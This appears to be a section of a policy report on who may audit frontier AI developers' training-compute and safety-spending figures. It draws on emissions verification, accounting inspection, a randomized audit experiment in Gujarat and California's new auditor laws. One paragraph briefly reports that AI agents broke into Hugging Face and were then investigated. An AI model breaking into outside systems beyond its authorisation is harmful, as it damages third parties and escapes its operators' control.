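CARB's *MRR Application for Accreditation of Verification Bodies* (2019) requires a verification body to have at least two accredited lead verifiers and five full-time employees, and to declare past enforcement actions. When CARB (2026) accredited a company under its transport-fuel programme, it cited the same staffing minimum, along with policies for preventing conflicts of interest. A small specialist firm can meet these requirements. CARB's *Mandatory GHG Reporting* list of verification bodies includes one with four verifiers and another with thirteen. The team of five suggested earlier for a compute audit would be about the size of the smaller one.

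The California Air Resources Board (CARB) requires verifiers of greenhouse gas reports to renew their accreditation every three years and evaluates their performance, according to its *Mandatory GHG Reporting* page on verification. The page also provides the checklist CARB uses to audit their work. A verifier who passed the exam but accepted bad data could therefore lose accreditation.

#### Conflicts, rotation and tolerance

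As the regulation stood in January 2025, verification bodies had to assess their conflicts of interest before accepting a client. A body that had helped the client build its emissions inventory or data system within the previous five years was rated as having a high conflict and couldn't do the verification. The same rule for compute would prevent a consultancy from designing a developer's workload log and then auditing the log's totals.

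The client also had to change verification bodies after six years (Justia, *California Code of Regulations*) and couldn't return to the old one for at least three. This is stricter than US auditing, where the lead partner must rotate but the firm can stay. The same rule for compute audits would require at least two qualified firms with no conflicts of interest, which might be hard to find at first.

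California allows errors of up to 5% of reported emissions before a report counts as materially misstated. But the company must still correct any smaller error that can be fixed, or the verifier must issue an adverse statement. A rule like this would have been useful in the invented compute audit with 2.9 million missing GPU-hours. If those hours turned out to be training, they would add 4.3% to the declared 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is within a 5% tolerance, but under California's rule the developer would still have to add them, which would bring its total above 10^26 FLOP.

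The tolerance is also less risky for emissions than for compute. In California's carbon market, a company that understates its emissions by 1% buys about 1% fewer permits than it should. Under the AI laws, a 1% error matters only if it puts the reported compute on the wrong side of a threshold.

These details may have changed, so a programme that borrows the rules should start from the latest text. OmnexFuturepast (2026), an accredited verification body, sent CARB comments on proposed amendments to the regulation in February 2026.

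### International standards for verifiers

Outside California's programme, many verification bodies follow ISO 14065, an international standard for organisations that check environmental information. It covers impartiality, competence, confidentiality and complaints, and national accreditation bodies assess organisations against it. ISO 14066 covers the people who do the checking. Like ISO/IEC 42006, it requires the team as a whole, rather than each member, to have the necessary knowledge. The team needs to understand the industry, how the industry measures emissions and how to audit data.

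Oregon accepts credentials from both the public and international systems. According to Oregon DEQ, the state's environmental agency, a person can lead a verification team there if they either hold California's accreditation or are a designated lead verifier at a body accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation organisation. Oregon separately approves specialists for particular industries. If the EU and California ever both required compute audits, one could similarly accept the other's auditors and test them only on its own counting rule.

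Accountants have had their own standard for emissions, ISAE 3410, since 2012. It includes guidance on estimates made when scientific knowledge of the emissions is incomplete. The IAASB is replacing it with ISSA 5000, which covers both limited and reasonable assurance of sustainability reports more generally, from emissions to working conditions. The new standard applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, though practitioners could adopt it earlier. Practitioners who aren't accountants can use it if they follow ethics and quality-management rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's.

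ISSA 5000 covers sustainability information, which might include the electricity used in training but doesn't obviously include a training-compute total. For that total, a practitioner would more likely use ISAE 3000, the general standard for assurance on subjects other than historical accounts. Under both standards, the practitioner must first decide whether the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The European Commission's rule for counting compute might pass with a note explaining how the developer resolved the unclear parts. "Safety spending" without a definition would not pass, and the practitioner should decline the engagement until the developer supplies one.

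### Does more education make better accountants?

States adopted the 150-hour rule in different years, which let researchers test this part of the licensing system. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) compares accountants who qualified under the rule with those who didn't, while allowing for differences between states and general changes over time.

After a state adopted the rule, about 15% fewer people took the CPA exam for the first time. The rule discouraged strong candidates as well as weak ones. Barrios found no difference in quality between the accountants who had qualified under the rule and those who hadn't. The two groups left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about equally well.

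These measures are indirect, since a person can have a successful career without being good at noticing a false invoice. Barrios also didn't randomly assign anyone to an extra year at university. And the study doesn't show that the exam or the licence is useless, because both groups had those. But it is good evidence that requiring thirty more credit hours kept many people out of the profession and produced little benefit that employers could see. Requiring a particular master's degree for a compute credential would probably exclude some of the few engineers who understand large training runs, for an equally doubtful benefit.

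States have replaced a year of study with a year of experience. This seems sensible, but it won't necessarily work better. The first people to qualify this way have only just started, and no comparable research on them exists.

### What the inspection results show

The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB put this share at 46% for 2023. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest figures, which are based on parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

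| Audit firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four US firms | 20% | 8% |
| Other US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

The 23% isn't an estimate for all audits, because inspectors choose most audits for their apparent risk and only some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, counts only one restatement among 312 audits reviewed (*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, 2026). That is only partly reassuring, because companies can't restate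 errors that nobody finds, and an auditor with too little evidence is less likely to find them.

The differences between firms are more informative about certification than the average is. The US firms all rely on people with the same licence, yet in 2025 the rate was 5% at Deloitte and 34% at BDO, another of the six largest. BDO's rate had been 86% two years earlier, and licensing rules didn't change enough in that time to explain the improvement. Staffing, supervision and internal review probably matter a great deal, although firms also have different clients and inspectors reviewed only 29 of BDO's audits in each of those two years. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and people for its fall from 37% to 5% over the same period.

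#### A better profession or a softer regulator

The latest improvement may not be entirely real. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, argues in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the Big Four's drop from 20% to 8% is implausibly fast. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% or 17%. He calculates that such a drop would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times.

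The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the audits got better, the inspections got easier, or the inspectors chose audits differently. Kramer suspects the regulator, and thinks the PCAOB's board may have removed findings after the firms objected. The SEC has replaced most of the board and cut the PCAOB's budget, and the four firms' latest reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, although the previous year's all had the same date. He admits this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

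PCAOB enforcement slowed after the board's chair left in July 2025. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases that year before the departure and five afterwards. The later cases accounted for less than 2% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties. But a change of leadership often interrupts casework, and fewer penalties don't show that inspectors overlooked anything.

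Figures from elsewhere are mixed. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% a year earlier. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that in a 2025 survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions, inspection findings at the largest audit networks rose again but remained below the levels of the earliest surveys.

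The deficiency rates that inspectors report are a poor test of whether inspection works, because the regulator being judged also produces the numbers. Firms have also tried to manipulate them. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because former staff had used stolen lists of upcoming inspections to revise audit files before the inspectors arrived.

A better comparison comes from foreign companies listed in the US. Some governments used to block PCAOB inspectors, so some of these companies' auditors could be inspected and others, under the same US rules, could not. Lamoreaux (2016), *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries differed in other ways,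 so the evidence is weaker than an experiment's, but it suggests that auditors do better work when they can be inspected.

The PCAOB now plans to look less at individual files and more at each firm's quality-control system. Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, reports that the SEC approved changes to the underlying standard, QC 1000, on 2 November 2026. The standard was originally due to take effect in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Checking systems may cover more of a firm's work for the same money, but a firm with good written procedures can still do a bad audit.

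### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to get honest audits comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India that required polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit by an approved firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state regulator.

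They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. Half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund
- independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, which is known as back-checking
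- in the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be

The researchers also arranged back-checks at plants under the old system to compare reported pollution with actual pollution. The existing audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that real measurements would not show.

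Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. In response, the plants cut their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much pollution normally varies between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties if reported accurately because the regulator reserved those penalties for extreme violations.

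Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time. They had the same qualifications and equipment at both, but reported more honestly at the plants with the new arrangement. So the false reports didn't come from a lack of skill, and another exam wouldn't have prevented them.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the second group got all of them. Central payment might do little without repeat measurements, or repeat measurements might be enough even when the client pays. The central fee was also higher than plants usually paid, which may have allowed auditors to do the work properly. The state had more to gain than a system whose auditors already fear inspection, because most of its audits were false.

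### What carries over to AI developers

Requiring supervised experience would also work well for compute audits, but hardly anyone has audited a large training run and could supervise others. CARB had a similar problem when it began, but it could recruit people with experience in related fields and train them in its own rules. A compute programme could pair financial auditors with data-centre engineers on trial audits of completed runs. The number of audits would limit how quickly people qualified. With 15 audits a year and one trainee on each, only five people a year could gain experience of three audits.

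Reviews of auditors' working papers would need few changes to work for AI audits. The reviewer would need access to the developer's confidential records, so most reviews would probably take place at the developer's offices.

Back-checks could work too, if they began during training. The Gujarat engineers could measure a chimney again because the factory was still running, but a finished training run leaves only records. If someone falsified the utilisation readings on 10 days of a 60-day run, an independent engineer who read the chips' counters on 12 randomly chosen days would have a 91% chance of checking at least one of those 10 days. The developer must not know the dates in advance, and the engineer would have to read the counters directly instead of receiving a file.

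For safety spending, a second auditor could repeat the checks on payroll and invoices but could not verify how the spending was classified, because no true value exists to compare with an auditor's answer.

Disciplining auditors depends more on legal authority than on technical knowledge. A private organisation could withdraw a compute certificate it had issued, but the auditor could keep working unless a law or regulator required the certificate. Accounting boards also punish people for breaking written rules. An auditor who ignored 2.9 million GPU-hours would be easy to discipline under any reasonable standard of evidence, but one who counted instruction training as safety work would have a good defence because no rule forbids it.

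### What accounting has that compute auditors don't

| | Company accounts | Emissions in California | Training compute | Safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | Detailed and mostly settled | Written into regulation, with standard factors | Detailed but non-binding in the EU, brief in California | None |
| Comparable clients | Thousands | Hundreds | Perhaps a dozen or two | The same few |
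| Past disputes to learn from | Decades of cases and guidance | More than a decade of verification | Almost none | None |

Having few clients also makes it harder for compute auditors to spot errors. An auditor of a supermarket chain can compare its profit margins with those of other chains and ask about anything unusual, but a compute auditor has few other training runs to compare with, and developers keep most of the details secret. If one developer reports 55% utilisation and another 35%, the auditor may not know whether the first made an error or has better engineers.

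Having so few audits also makes inspection results hard to interpret. Suppose a regulator reviewed all 15 compute audits in a year, and the auditors were careless enough that each audit had a 20% chance of a serious deficiency. In about one year in six, the regulator would find at most one deficient audit and might reasonably conclude that the auditors were doing well. The PCAOB can notice a change from 20% to 8% because it reviews about 250 Big Four audits a year, and even then, people disagree about what caused the change.

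No rulebook covers every case, so accountants also rely on precedent. When they aren't sure how to treat an unusual contract, they can consult published interpretations, old enforcement cases and colleagues who have seen something similar. A compute auditor who has to decide whether nine discarded batches of synthetic text were failed experiments has only the wording of the Commission's guidelines, and a reviewer would have no earlier decision to compare the answer with. Regulators could start building a record of precedents by publishing anonymised decisions on difficult cases, which would also help auditors classify safety projects.

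## Who may audit frontier developers now, and who pays them?

At the end of 2026, an auditor of an AI developer in California needs neither a licence nor accreditation from the state. From 1 January 2029, the state will ban unregistered firms from carrying out one kind of AI audit. Auditors of listed companies already need a licence, and verifiers of Californian emissions reports need state accreditation.

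The rules come from two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. SB 813 creates an optional status, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors that show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Neither law requires auditors to show that they can calculate training compute.

### Registration under AB 1405

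From 2029, a person or firm must register with California's Government Operations Agency before offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit". Under the enacted text, published by CalMatters, applicants submit their contact details, the state laws they audit against, any relevant certifications, and a description of their services in up to 500 words. They also submit a standard operating procedure that cites the standards they apply and explains the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. They can black out trade secrets.

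The law sets no examination or minimum experience for registration, and an applicant with no certifications can apparently leave that part of the application blank. The agency must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The operating procedures may turn out to be the most useful part of the register. For example, anyone who understood the calculation would know not to hire a firm that wrote that it takes utilisation from the client's monitoring screen.

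The law requires the people assigned to each audit to have, between them, the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialist expertise. This suits compute audits, which need a mixed team, but the firm itself decides whether its team is competent. Auditors must also follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist, but none yet exists for counting training compute.

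### The independence rules

A registered auditor can't take on an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also can't evaluate its own work. This ban has no time limit, unlike the five-year ban in California's emissions rules.

Accounts of AB 1405 differ on its 12-month rule, probably because the rule changed as the bill moved through the legislature. One draft would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client, and barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law drops the waiting period and narrows the ban. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if the client employed that person in the previous 12 months in a job that involved material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

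Suppose an engineer who ran a developer's job scheduler leaves for an audit firm on 1 March 2029. The firm can't assign her to audit the scheduler until March 2030, but it could assign her sooner to audit something at the developer that she had no material part in.

The law is more lenient about people moving from auditor to developer. Individuals can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are working on its audit, but they can start negotiating the day after it ends. AI developers pay very well and the pool of specialists is small, so an auditor might go easy on a company they hope to join. The dropped 12-month ban would have reduced that temptation, but it could also have discouraged engineers from becoming auditors.

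### Licensed accountants

CPAs still have to register, but if they follow their profession's own standards, the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and on what a report must contain. This saves accounting firms from following two sets of rules that mostly overlap.

The exemption may be broader than legislators intended. The list that contains the independence rules also requires a competent team and compliance with any further professional standards the agency adopts. On a plain reading, CPAs doing assurance work satisfy the whole list by following their own standards. If the agency later required every compute audit team to include someone who had trained a large model, an accounting firm could argue that it was exempt. The profession's standards require competence but don't define it for training compute.

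### Enforcement

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may investigate. If it finds a violation, it gives the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem, after which it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the state's attorney general. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who report them. If the auditor is a CPA, the agency notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

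The statute provides for investigations after complaints, but not for routine inspections like the PCAOB's. The people most likely to notice a careless compute audit are the developer, which may not object, and the auditor's own staff. The agency can adopt regulations and might use them to add inspections, though that would cost more. The agency estimated that a 2025 draft of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to a California Senate committee's analysis. Registration fees can cover up to the reasonable cost of the programme. If 100 auditors split a $5 million bill equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which would be negligible for a large accounting firm but significant for a specialist firm of five people.

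### IVO designation under SB 813

IVO status is closer to accreditation, because the state judges the applicant. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must document their qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose. The agency must consider whether they can assess an AI system's risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain independent of the companies they assess.

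The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds it must consider include misleading statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write two sets of audit standards, one for meeting the law's minimum requirements and one for exceeding them, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted law has no commission. Instead, the Government Operations Agency will draw on existing standards and consult working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers would know which records a training run produces, but they would also help set the criteria for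 their employers' auditors.

A firm that specialised in compute accounting might not qualify as an IVO, since the designation is for expertise in assessing risk. The criteria also refer to AI systems "in operation", while a compute audit examines how a developer made the model. An expert in evaluating biological-weapons risk could become an IVO without knowing how to measure training compute. If a developer announced that an IVO had confirmed its training compute, readers could not assume that the state had checked the IVO's ability to do so.

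### Would a compute audit be a "covered AI audit"?

Both laws cover only audits of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so the answer seems to depend on what the developer asks the auditor to examine.

| What the auditor examines | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer follows its published safety framework | Yes | SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with their frameworks |
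| The system that tracks whether a run has passed 10^26 operations | Probably | No law requires such a system, but a developer near the threshold can't be sure of complying without one |
| A declared total of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Probably not | The total is a number, not a control |
| A total declared only to the European Commission | No | The duty comes from EU law |
| A safety share published on the company's website | Probably not | No state law requires the figure |
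| A safety share promised in the company's framework | Possibly | The developer must keep the promises in its framework |

SB 53 bans materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that a developer needs reliable internal records of its safety spending to avoid making such a statement, and that an audit of those records is therefore covered. But the same argument would cover almost any record behind a public safety claim, so a court might not accept it.

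If AB 1405 doesn't cover an audit, none of its protections apply. Suppose the invented developer hires a firm to confirm its total of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and that audit isn't covered. The firm wouldn't have to register, disclose gaps in its evidence or keep its working papers for ten years, and it could assign the engineer who ran the scheduler a month earlier. If the developer hired the same firm to audit its threshold-tracking system, all these rules would probably apply, even though the firm would read many of the same records. The agency could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in its regulations whether figures used to determine who the law covers are within its scope.

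### Faster deadlines, and the November recommendations

On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up both laws. It moved the agency's deadline for publishing its IVO criteria under SB 813 from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The date for the auditor register is less clear. A law firm's summary on Mondaq gives both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* also gives 1 December, so the May date was probably confused with the IVO deadline. The order doesn't change the ban's start date of 1 January 2029, so the register could open more than a year before registration becomes compulsory.

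The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including outside verification of developers' safety frameworks and auditors stationed at their offices. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers.

The state published the recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page plan meant to ensure that auditors assess risks accurately rather than perform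 "regulatory theater".

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several recommendations that would change who may audit. The state would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or expertise. It would consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. Legislators could not introduce bills based on these recommendations until 7 December.

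One proposal would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, which would give auditors a new figure to check. Like training compute, this figure would need a counting rule. Suppose an AI agent uses 1,000 GPU-hours to write code and launches experiments that use another 50,000. The developer could report 1,000 GPU-hours or 51,000, depending on whether the experiments count. An auditor could check either figure if the developer kept a workload log that linked each experiment to the agent that started it.

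### Illinois, Washington and the EU

Neither California law requires developers to be audited. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual third-party audits starting in 2028, which creates steady work for auditors that California's laws alone may not. Auditors probably wouldn't have to register in California to do Illinois audits, because AB 1405 appears to use "state law" to mean California law.

No federal law sets qualifications for the auditors of frontier developers. The accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court.

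Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to investigate systemic risks or to assess compliance when the information it has requested from the provider isn't enough. The experts must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI providers. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. Such an evaluation could examine a disputed compute total, but only if the Commission decides to start one. For routine testing, signatories to the EU's code of practice arrange outside evaluations of their riskiest models, with some exceptions. These evaluators test how the model behaves and don't check the developer's compute calculations.

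| Arrangement | Who qualifies | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Any registered auditor | The developer | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| SB 813 | Auditors the state designates | The developer | Risks of AI systems |
| California's November recommendations | Auditors the state licenses | Possibly the state | Safety during training, development and deployment |
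| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Independent experts | The European Commission | Compliance and systemic risk |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose a more complete system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A single body would set standards, certify auditors, review their audits and revoke credentials. California's laws provide for some of these functions but not the routine review of audits.

The paper also proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves audits of limited length, and the highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. To check a compute total, an auditor at the lowest level might compare invoices with a scheduler log after the training run. At the highest level, the auditor would need to read the chips' counters throughout the run and look for undeclared clusters. Much of the technology for that is unproven,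 so no auditor could provide the highest level today, even if a regulator demanded it.

### When the developer pays

California lets developers pay their auditors. Under AB 1405, reasonable compensation is not in itself a conflict of interest. SB 813 lets IVOs charge market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a favourable report, but it can decide whether to hire the same auditor next year. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, CalMatters reports.

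Critics of this arrangement often compare it to credit ratings. Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s bond issuers have mostly paid for the grades. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies competed to rate securities built from mortgages, and gave top grades to many that later collapsed. An issuer that expected a poor grade from one agency could go to another.

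A developer could shop for a compute auditor in the same way. The invented developer might ask three firms whether they count recomputation, then hire the one that leaves it out, keeping the total below California's threshold. None of the firms would have to lie. A clear counting rule would solve this problem better than any rule about payment.

The comparison with credit ratings is also weaker for compute because a rating is a forecast, which can be honest and still turn out wrong, while a compute total describes something that has already happened. A second auditor can recalculate the total if the developer has kept the records. Classifying safety spending is more like rating a bond, but people eventually learn whether a bond defaults, and no later event shows that a research project was really capabilities work.

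#### Speed and price

A market for audits may also reward the fastest and cheapest firms. The developer pays for a thorough audit and may have to delay a release for it, while much of the benefit goes to regulators and the public. Suppose one firm offers to read the chips' counters throughout a 60-day run for $800,000, and another offers to check a single day for $200,000. If both would issue the same short statement of limited assurance, many developers would choose the second firm.

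The developer could easily afford the audit. Computing for the hypothetical training run cost about $144 million, so even the $800,000 audit would add less than 0.6% to that. The delay may matter more to a company racing its competitors, which is a reason to begin the audit while the model is still training.

Some buyers want thorough audits. SB 813 makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, when somebody sues over harm from an AI system, so a developer that expects lawsuits would want an audit that stands up to hostile questioning. But the provision covers only audits that follow a standard identified under the law, and the agency has not identified one yet. Regulators could help by setting minimum procedures, so that every audit firm had to price the same basic work, and by inspecting working papers to check that the work was done.

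#### Dependence on a few clients

Independence is harder to achieve than in ordinary auditing because there are so few frontier developers. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm's independence is threatened when one listed client, or another client of similar public importance, regularly provides more than 15% of its fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below that level. With 15 developers, only two such firms could do so.

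Large accounting firms wouldn't have this problem, since they have thousands of other clients. But a firm that earns far more from a developer's tax or consulting work than from its compute audit may not want to upset the developer by questioning 0.3 million unexplained GPU-hours. AB 1405's general ban on conflicting business relationships could cover this, though the law doesn't limit fees for other work, and accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

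#### Assigned auditors and pooled funds

If the state assigned auditors, an audit firm would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency. The experiment in Gujarat combined random assignment with payment from a central fund, and auditors reported far more honestly. Under California's November recommendations, the state would consider only random assignment. The recommendations also include a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, not to the auditors.

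The surcharge could discourage thorough audits, which would already be harder to sell. At a rate of 10%, for example, it would add $80,000 to the cost of the $800,000 audit and $20,000 to the cost of the $200,000 audit. A flat charge for each developer would raise money without widening the price gap between them.

A pooled fund would collect money from all developers and pay the auditors from it. Fifteen audits at $800,000 each would cost $12 million a year. Dividing this cost in proportion to revenue, rather than declared training compute, would avoid giving every developer another reason to declare less compute.

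Assignment also has drawbacks. A state official might send a firm with little experience of reinforcement learning to a developer that relies on it heavily. If only four firms were qualified and two had conflicts of interest, random assignment would choose between the remaining two, and the developer could easily guess which one it would get. The state would also need to set fees high enough to pay for careful work, since a firm that can't lose the client risks less by doing the minimum.

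### Access, and what METR's investigation cost

An independent auditor with a secure income still depends on the developer for evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and METR investigated the break-in. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. It used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

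An investigator that needs $400,000 in free credits from a company can't easily continue if the company withdraws them. The credits are not a fee, though, and they don't show that METR's findings were biased. Using a related model adds a technical risk, since it may share the blind spots of the models under investigation. A compute auditor would need far fewer credits, because adding up GPU-hours takes an ordinary database, not a frontier model, but it would depend just as much on the developer for scheduler logs and chip counters.

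Neither California law gives auditors a right to these records. A developer can refuse, and a registered auditor conducting a covered audit must then list any material gap in its report. But AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the client, and no one has to publish it. A developer could announce that a registered auditor had examined its controls and keep the list of gaps to itself. Requiring developers to publish the list whenever they publicise an audit would prevent this without exposing much confidential information.

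Newsom's order asked experts to consider stationing auditors at the developer's offices, which would improve access and allow back-checks while a model is still training. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations. That would make it harder for the company to depend on a single friendly one, but the company could still ask the evaluators to leave, since they come by invitation.

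A contract could make that harder. The developer could commit to a fixed term, list the records the auditor may see, and agree to let the auditor tell the regulator if it loses access. For a compute audit, the list would have to include the ledger, the cloud invoices and the counters on every cluster.

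## Can auditors be certified before the definitions are settled?

The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general assurance standard, allows practitioners to accept an engagement only if their team is competent and the criteria are suitable. A certificate is evidence of competence, but it can't make up for unsuitable criteria. If the client won't improve the criteria, even the best-qualified team with access to every ledger, invoice and chip counter must decline, unless the law requires it to do the work. In that case, its report may not claim to follow the standard.

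Auditors can't avoid this problem by offering a weaker conclusion. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, points out that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. Agreed-upon procedures avoid the problem only because the auditor gives no conclusion.

### Five tests for two figures

Criteria are suitable if they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Relevant criteria produce a figure that helps its users make decisions, and complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions. Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria are free from bias, and understandable criteria make sense to the people who use the figure.

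| Test | Training compute | Safety share of spending or compute |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Passes for a regulator applying a threshold | Depends on the reader, since no legal decision uses it |
| Completeness | Mostly passes under the European Commission's guidelines, doubtful under SB 53 | Fails without a list of activities, a period and a denominator |
| Reliability | Can fail close to a threshold | Fails without a written rule, and nobody has tested the existing rules |
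| Neutrality | Mostly passes, though the Commission's exemption for public data can favour developers that publish it | Fails if the developer picks whichever definition looks best |
| Understandability | Passes for a regulator, with a note on method | Fails for readers who have different ideas of "safety" |

The second invented developer's total fails on reliability, because one auditor could certify 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and another 10.5 × 10^25, which fall on either side of California's threshold. ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different figures could both count as "properly prepared" under a law. If they could, the law is probably too vague to use alone, and the company should explain its reading in a basis-of-preparation note. The auditor then reports against both the law and the note. If this developer's note said that the total leaves out synthetic data, any competent auditor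 could confirm 9.5 × 10^25, though California might still reject that reading.

If the same developer had used ten times as much compute, every possible total would be well above the threshold, and SB 53 would be precise enough for an auditor to establish that. The same criteria can therefore be suitable for one engagement and unsuitable for another.

The Commission's guidelines are better suited to serve as audit criteria. Practitioners may presume that criteria are suitable if a recognised body of experts issued them through a transparent process, unless something suggests otherwise. The AI Office consulted on a draft, so the guidelines may qualify for this presumption. But they don't clearly distinguish failed experiments from discarded data, and an auditor should question their suitability wherever that distinction could change the result.

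A safety share is hard to make neutral, even under a written rule. Dean and Larsen's rule understates safety work by leaving out anything that also benefits capabilities. That may suit an official enforcing a slowdown, but it would mislead a job applicant comparing how much two companies do for safety. Readers also misunderstand these figures, as Bloomberg's description of Anthropic's safety share showed. A narrower statement, such as "$0.2 billion on the projects listed below", could pass all five tests because it doesn't depend on what "safety" means.

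### The case for waiting

Certifying auditors before the definitions are settled could do harm. Suppose one certified auditor signs off on a safety share of 2% for one developer, and a second signs off on 12% for another. Readers will think the developer with 12% is more careful, though both may have done the same work and counted it differently. Readers might have been more suspicious of the figures if the auditors had not been certified.

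Certified auditors would also be hard to hold responsible. ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides AI audits, told the NTIA that auditors should be liable for falsely assuring people that a company complies, but it would be difficult to prove an assurance false without a settled rule. Auditors trained in one reading of an unsettled rule would also have a reason to defend it against a better one.

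The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, objects that California is acting while standards are still developing. This objection is stronger against SB 813, under which the state will vouch for some auditors' expertise, than against AB 1405, which only creates a register. Registration under AB 1405 doesn't become compulsory until 2029, so standards bodies have some time to develop them further.

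However, waiting helps only if somebody can write good definitions without much experience of applying them. American officials tried to do this in 1917, as Previts recounts in *American Accountancy, An Overview, 1900-1925*. The first chairman of the Federal Trade Commission proposed standard financial statements, standard audit procedures and a national register of accountants. Most of the plan came to nothing because, Previts explains, it assumed a set of basic accounting principles that nobody had yet worked out.

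### Certifying people first

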